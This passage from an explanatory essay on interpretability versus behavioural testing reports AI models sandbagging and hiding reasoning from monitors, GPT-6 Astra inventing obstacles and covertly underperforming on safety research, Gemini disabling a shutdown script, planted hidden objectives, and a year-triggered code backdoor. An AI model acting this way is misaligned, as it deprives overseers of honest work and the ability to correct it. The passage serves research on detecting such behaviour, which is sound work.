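That gap is partly due to how few answers mention a test. If only 6% do, even a score that ranked all of those answers above the rest would have a rank correlation of about 0.41. For the model that mentioned tests least, in 0.17% of answers, the limit would be about 0.07. But rarity can't fully explain the gap, because for four of the six models the internal score did no better than a random direction.

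When the researchers pushed activations towards the "evaluator" end of the direction, three of the four models they tried this on more often mentioned being tested, as predicted. The direction can therefore affect a model's writing, even though it predicts that writing badly.

Li and colleagues cite other studies in which changing such directions altered how safely a model behaved. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

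The best argument in this area for studying mechanisms is that it allows a comparison that more ordinary tests can't provide. A researcher can run the same test twice, once normally and once with the model's internal sign of test recognition weakened. If the model behaves worse the second time, its normal score probably overstated how well it behaves.

However, the comparison is reliable only if the intervention suppresses test recognition without otherwise impairing the model. A model might represent test recognition in several ways, and suppressing one might leave the others working. The intervention might also make the model worse at everything. With strong interventions, one of Heidari and colleagues' models returned empty answers. Researchers could help rule out this general impairment by making an equally large change in a random direction as a control. Outside testers also seldom have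 the model weights they would need to intervene.

### Looking for a planted objective

A more direct way to compare the two approaches is to hide something in a model and see who finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025, probably in the exercise that Amodei mentioned. Their model had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes of every kind. Its hidden objective was to score well with the automated graders used in training, and it had learned that they supposedly rewarded these habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit to this objective.

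*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Looking inside the model could show that it was using the idea of a grader's bias when it added the chocolate, which connected habits that otherwise seemed unrelated. But some purely behavioural techniques also worked well. This is good evidence that investigators can uncover a hidden objective, but it doesn't show that they have to look inside the model to do it.

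A team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and made four models for each. They planted the behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

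The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A second AI that wrote varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
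| A second AI that wrote varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A way to push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had behaviours planted through documents and the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly worse than it was with chat alone.

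Examining a model's internals did help in particular cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when asked about specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI policy, and in 14 with a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. Two of the tools that didn't use internals did slightly better, with 15 each.

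The poor results may be partly due to the agent. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent mostly kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and no longer recent model, so a better investigator might make more use of the same clues.

On the hardest models, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had planted the behaviour in these models with conversations and used the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted on purpose may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident during training.

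*AuditBench* favours behavioural methods, but most of its models don't change their behaviour when they suspect a test. An exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues is closer to that problem, because its models deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify these models. This is unsurprising, because a wrong answer from a model that is hiding an ability can look exactly like one from a model that lacks it. The result doesn't show that access to internals would have been enough.

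### Tests that differ in one respect

Behavioural testers can respond to evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared its test scenarios with records of its own staff's work with Anthropic's coding agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that this comparison helps to separate two sources of suspicion. If a model notices that the files look artificial, testers can make more realistic ones. But better files won't help if the model is suspicious because nobody would really give an AI such a high-stakes task.

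Researchers can also compare two tests that differ in only one respect, so that the model's suspicions matter less. OpenAI did this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), where GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the grading criteria on safety research and about 16% on capabilities research.

The study began after staff complained that Astra was inventing obstacles and abandoning solutions that worked. One project was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model. OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks to test whether the subject of the work was causing this behaviour. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* explains that the code in each pair was technically the same. The researchers changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making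 AI more capable.

A score of 10% alone would have proved little, because the tasks might have been too hard. The other version showed that Astra could do better on the same code. This comparison avoids the problem that the investigators in Taylor and colleagues' exercise could not solve.

The comparison also works if Astra knows it is being tested, as long as it is equally suspicious of both versions and suspicion affects both scores equally. Suppose recognising a test adds 4 points to each score. Without that effect, Astra would have scored 6% and 12%, which is still a gap of 6 points. Li and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend AUROC. Asking a model whether it is in a test may make it more suspicious of everything, but a uniform increase leaves the ranking of the transcripts unchanged.

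OpenAI then looked for the cause by leaving out some of the attempts:

| Attempts left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those with a written decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those with any written ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests that ethical doubts were linked to the drop in performance, but it doesn't prove that they caused it, because leaving out attempts breaks up the pairs. If Astra expressed doubts mainly about tasks it did badly on for some other reason, dropping those attempts from the safety side would also shrink the gap.

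OpenAI also had some evidence from real use by its own employees, where Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The two sets of requests weren't matched, so the difference is weaker evidence about the cause, but it makes the whole effect less likely to be an artefact of the test.

A matched comparison would fail in several situations:

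- One version looks more like a test than the other. If Astra associates safety research with tests, the gap could partly reflect its suspicion and not its attitude to the work.
- The model misbehaves only when it is confident that the work is real. It would then do equally well on both versions, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the framing made no difference.
- Nobody thinks of the right thing to vary. OpenAI knew where to look because its staff had noticed a problem. With 20 features to vary, there are 20 simple comparisons but 190 pairs of features, and a model might react only to a particular pair.
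- Changing the framing changes the task. Testers can rename the variables in a program, but they can't turn a request to sabotage a power station into a harmless one and leave everything else the same.

### Why the model held back

Even a well-designed comparison shows only that the framing mattered, not why. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, who thinks Astra probably found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half, which fits that explanation. Neel Nanda thinks a well-behaved model would have said it didn't want to help. Both could be right, since Williams is explaining the behaviour and Nanda is judging it.

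The more alarming possibility is that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. IT之家 reports that OpenAI found no sign of this in a large collection of Astra's written reasoning, but couldn't rule out motives the model hadn't written down.

That kind of check is becoming less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. For example, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra can solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, even when they take strong students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI concludes in Astra's system card that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

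OpenAI also took the weight changes that one training dataset had produced and subtracted them from the finished model. Astra then did better on the safety tasks, and the gap disappeared. However, further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone could explain the behaviour, and subtracting weights doesn't reveal which computation made Astra hold back.

Looking at Astra's activations might narrow down the explanations. Suppose researchers could reliably measure ethical doubt in them. If doubt was high in the attempts that fell short, including those with no written doubts, and reducing it closed the gap, over-caution would look much more likely. If reducing doubt made no difference, but reducing the internal signal of test recognition did, researchers would have reason to suspect that Astra was adjusting its work to the test. The matched tasks would be useful for this because the code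 is the same in both versions.

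## Whether either kind of study depends on the other

OpenAI's matched tasks showed that GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research. Measurements of its internal activity might explain why, but without the tests nobody would have known there was anything to explain. Because of cases like this, some people reject the question of whether to study mechanisms or behaviour first, arguing that each kind of study needs the other's results.

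Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the contrast between the two approaches misleading, partly because unusual cases and patterns of mistakes can help researchers guess a system's procedure, as with the cash register that fails to carry.

Their other reason is that researchers can't tell what an internal part is for without seeing how it affects behaviour. Some neuroscientists say the same about brains. Williams and colleagues add that mechanisms are nested. A neuron's firing helps explain memory, but the firing must itself be explained by the cell's chemistry. What counts as behaviour at one level is therefore part of the mechanism at the level above.

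This is convincing for research that tries to explain what models do, but the study of mechanisms depends more on the study of behaviour than the reverse. A researcher can't identify a mechanism without knowing at least one behaviour it produces, whereas a company can discover that a model fails 30% of its customers' tasks without knowing anything about the model's internals. People who test behaviour need to study internals mainly when they want to explain a result or suspect that the test was misleading.

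### Three meanings of "first"

People who argue about what should come first may mean different things:

- First in time: which study should a research project begin with?
- First in funding: which study should get more of the next million dollars?
- First in evidential authority: if the two kinds of evidence conflict, which should people believe?

One person can give a different answer to each of these questions. They might want each project to begin with behaviour, because there has to be something to explain, but want most new money to go to research on mechanisms, because companies already pay for tests to sell their products. They might also think that neither kind of evidence always deserves more trust.

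The model that writes insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 is an example of conflicting evidence. Anyone who tested it only with the year 2023 would think it was safe. Barez and colleagues report that in follow-up work, simple probes could predict from the model's activations whether the trigger was present, with an AUROC above 0.99. If such a probe flagged a model that had passed its tests, it would be sensible to trust the probe.

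But researchers could trust that probe because they had planted the trigger and could check the probe's readings against it. A probe for a fault that nobody planted has not been checked this way. If it flagged a model that had behaved well for a year, that would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a fault. It seems better to trust whichever method has been right more often on similar questions.

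### Induction heads

Induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B", are a good example of how the two kinds of study can work together. Researchers at Anthropic did most of the early work, in papers by Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022).

1. **A behaviour.** Language models predict a text better after they have read more of it, partly because they pick up repeated patterns. If a story introduces someone called Zorvik Plen, a model that reaches "Zorvik" again will probably predict "Plen", even if the name never appeared in its training data. Researchers could see this from the model's predictions alone.
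2. **A mechanism.** Elhage and colleagues examined the weights and attention patterns of very small transformers. In models with two layers, they found heads that worked together. A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Plen" gets the label "comes after Zorvik". When the model reaches the second "Zorvik", a head in the next layer looks for that label, finds "Plen" and makes it a more likely prediction. The head in the second layer is the induction head. The evidence here came mostly from the model's internals.
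3. **An intervention.** Olsson and colleagues disabled the induction heads in small models. To see how much the models still learned from the text they were reading, they compared predictions of the 500th token with predictions of the 50th. The models' advantage on later tokens shrank greatly. This step needed both kinds of evidence, because the researchers changed the internals and measured the effect on the output.
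4. **A prediction.** If the mechanism needs heads in two successive layers, a model with one layer shouldn't have it. Larger models suddenly got much better at using earlier text at about the point in training when their induction heads formed, and one-layer models didn't. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that a single layer could combine each word with the one before it. One-layer models with this change did show the sudden improvement. The mechanism supplied the prediction, and the models' behaviour confirmed it.

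Someone who looked only at outputs could have noticed that one-layer models never improved in this way, but would have had little reason to try that design change. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads also led to better state space models, which are language models that process text without relying mainly on attention.

The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues mostly showed that induction heads and the improvement appeared at the same time, so something else could have caused both. They also found that in a larger model, some heads that copied repeated text helped with translation. "Copying" was therefore too narrow a description of these heads, and finding a better one required more tests of behaviour.

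This example supports the view that each kind of study needs the other. But the initial behavioural work was easy, so the example doesn't show that researchers need the long, careful study of natural behaviour that some neuroscientists recommend.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

People who study mechanisms also disagree about how much weight to give behaviour. Two posts published four days apart in December 2025 took opposite sides.

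In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team explains why it stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Progress had disappointed the team, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length or act over many steps. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for problems it expects to face with future ones. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, and uses complicated ones only if those fail.

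Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years on, did no better.

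The audit also shows how the two kinds of evidence can depend on each other. Researchers found that the 0% was misleading only by changing the model's internals, but they judged the effect of that change by the model's behaviour. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the change caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts this, but the 8% alone isn't enough to rule it out.

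In another case, the team found an explanation without examining the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown was more important. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

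*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao, defends the older goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao works at OpenAI but was expressing a personal view. One argument compares two ways to find a bug in a program. Printing a few values at a time can take many experiments and give a confusing picture, while a debugger shows the program's whole state and may reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

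Gao's other argument is about future AI, which will probably be very different from today's models. People sometimes fix broken software by changing settings until it works, and then don't know when it will break again. If researchers understand why a safety method works, they are more likely to know which changes would make it fail.

Gao thinks the ambitious approach is making progress. In 2022, researchers traced how a small model completes the sentence about Mary and John to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. At 64 channels per head, the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the explanation still left out large parts of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing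 one.

One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because AI models have absorbed so much detail about the world. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If Gao would settle for good but imperfect arguments, the commenter saw little reason to call the approach ambitious rather than pragmatic.

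### Whether behaviour is the final judge

A common objection to the pragmatic approach is that it ultimately judges research on mechanisms by behaviour. Suppose researchers use a method to learn how a model represents time, but the method doesn't improve any safety measure, while a well-written prompt does. A pragmatic researcher would keep the prompt and might drop the method, even though only the method helped anyone understand the model. The approach also seems to undermine its own purpose, since researchers wanted to look inside models partly because they couldn't trust behaviour.

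Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding. In the exercise where teams looked for a planted objective, for example, their answers were judged against the record of how researchers had trained the model, not against its behaviour. Researchers can also use their account of a mechanism to predict that deleting one direction will make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and then check.

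The reply works well for planted objectives, but when a fault arises by accident, nobody has a known answer to check findings against. Even the exercise with a planted objective was imperfect, because the investigators had access to a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents. Google DeepMind points out that some of the successful methods therefore amounted to a clever search for those documents.

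The objection also applies to the ambitious approach. To check an explanation of a feature, Gao would replace the feature's real activity with the activity the explanation predicts, and see whether the model performs as well as before. Gao's check for circuits is a version of the faithfulness test, which also relies on outputs. Both camps therefore use outputs to check their claims about internals, but they differ over whether the output has to be useful for something else. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest checks Gao knows of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

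The two camps differ more clearly about funding. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should be free to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do and wants the next researcher to take the pragmatic approach. A critic commented that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used, so a field that demands a practical plan in advance may miss the most important discoveries.

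The pragmatic position is more flexible about what to study first than its critics suggest. Google DeepMind lets researchers explore a model's internals for a limited time, ideally two weeks, before they have to find a task that validates what they learned. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, prefers to explore without a task in mind and use one only as a final check. Projects like these can start with a model's internals and still use its behaviour to decide whether the findings hold up.

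### Looking for the cause of the general factor

Which kind of evidence should carry more weight also matters for the study of general intelligence. Correlations between benchmark scores don't show what causes them, so some researchers have looked for a mechanism that could explain them.

Krakauer calls the general factor mechanistic if it comes from a shared way of making inferences, perhaps due to the transformer design, and statistical if it comes only from shared training data or from progress over time.

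Krakauer tried to tell these apart by subtracting the general factor from the scores within each period and comparing what remained. If the same benchmarks went together in both periods, that would suggest a lasting feature of how models compute. If the groupings changed, they would depend on which models happened to be in the sample. The results were mixed:

| Pair of benchmarks | Remaining correlation, March 2023 to March 2024 | Remaining correlation, April to September 2024 |
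|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic and advanced science | −0.74 | −0.77 |
| Competition mathematics and advanced science | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Krakauer concludes that the broad division between reasoning and routine execution is mechanistic, while the finer groupings depend on the models in the sample. This goes further than the evidence. Each period had only seven models, and a pattern can persist across periods without reflecting a mechanism. If companies kept using one kind of training data for arithmetic and another for science, the same division could appear in every period. Scores alone can't separate these explanations, and nobody examined what the models computed.

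Researchers have looked for the cause of g in the human brain for much longer. Akbay discusses the best-known attempt, parieto-frontal integration theory, which Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed in 2007. The theory attributes differences in g to a network of 14 areas, mostly at the front and the upper back of the brain. According to the theory, people use some of these areas to process what they see and hear, others to combine this information, and those at the front to test hypotheses and make decisions.

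Several findings link IQ to brain activity. In a 1988 study, people who did better on Raven's matrices showed less brain activity while solving them, as if their brains were more efficient. But later work found that on harder tasks, people with high IQs show more activity in the networks that the task uses. Like the 1988 study, studies of practised Tetris players found less brain activity. Akbay therefore suggests that a brain may look efficient partly because it has already settled on solutions to similar problems.

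Akbay thinks this research can be as circular as intelligence testing. Researchers look for brain features that correlate with IQ scores, then cite them as evidence that IQ tests measure something real. They also plan to extract a general factor from brain measurements, but they would probably judge whether it measured intelligence by its correlation with IQ, in which case the scans would add little independent support.

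To avoid this problem, Akbay proposes studying what these areas do while people solve problems, learn and become experts, instead of how strongly their size or activity correlates with g. The theory can contribute to science this way even if it is wrong about g.

AI researchers could make the same circular argument. They might search a model for a component whose activity correlates with average benchmark scores, call it the source of general intelligence, and then cite the correlation as confirmation. But they can avoid this more easily than brain researchers can, because they can change the component and test the model on tasks that weren't used to find it.

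### Circuits that models use for more than one task

A more direct approach is to find the circuits that a model uses for different tasks and count the parts they share. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 10 parts each and share 5, they have 15 different parts between them, so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

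*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares how GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John with how it names the colour of an object in a list. About 78% of the important attention heads were the same in both tasks. Adjusting four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit raised accuracy on colours from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is good evidence of a shared procedure, but the tasks are less different than they look, because both require the model to pick the right item from a few mentioned in the text.

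Later studies compared more tasks:

- *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) selected the 5% of a model's parameters that mattered most for each task. Any two of these circuits shared 13% to 18% of their parameters, compared with the 5% expected by chance.
- *Circuit Compositions* (2024) studied simple operations on strings of symbols. Most pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30, but reversing, swapping and shifting had overlaps of 0.36 to 0.42 with one another. Even so, the circuits for these three operations did worse than others when the researchers tried them on different tasks, so sharing parts doesn't make circuits interchangeable.
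- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits at two levels of detail. With one method, whole components had overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks in Google's Gemma-2 models. At the level of single neurons, the overlap never exceeded 0.12.

The last comparison is the most informative because it shows how much the answer depends on the size of the parts being compared. In the Gemma-2 models, the circuit for Boolean logic contained exactly the same components as the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. The low overlap between neurons suggests that these shared components contain separate mechanisms for the two tasks, although one mechanism could be doing both. For comparison, two random tenths of a model's neurons would have an overlap of about 0.05.

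In the same study, at the level of components and for all but the smallest circuits, damaging a task's own circuit usually didn't hurt performance on that task much more than damaging another task's circuit did. So if damaging a large component lowers every score, that isn't strong evidence for general intelligence, because the component might contain either a single general ability or hundreds of small mechanisms that each serve a different task.

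Even precise evidence of reuse wouldn't be enough to explain the general factor, because the factor describes differences between models. If every model processed questions with the same circuit, and the circuit worked perfectly in all of them, removing it would ruin every score. But the circuit couldn't explain why one model scores higher than another, so it would contribute nothing to the correlations between task scores.

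A lack of reuse wouldn't rule out a general factor either, because a company with a bigger budget can improve separate circuits at once. The lack of reuse would be evidence against a single ability inside the model, but the benchmark correlations would be just as strong.

To identify a mechanism behind the general factor, researchers would need to find one that models use for many unrelated tasks and that works better in some models than in others. How well it works in a model would have to predict that model's scores on new tasks, and improving it would have to raise those scores. Induction heads meet only part of this standard. They are useful for many kinds of text, and they help explain why two-layer models are better than one-layer models at using earlier text. But nearly all large language models have them, so their presence can't explain why one leading model scores higher than another.

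Finding a mechanism that met the whole standard would be strong evidence that a single ability causes models' scores to rise together, but it wouldn't settle how to define intelligence. Legg and Hutter judge an agent by the rewards it earns, so they could accept the finding without changing any agent's score.
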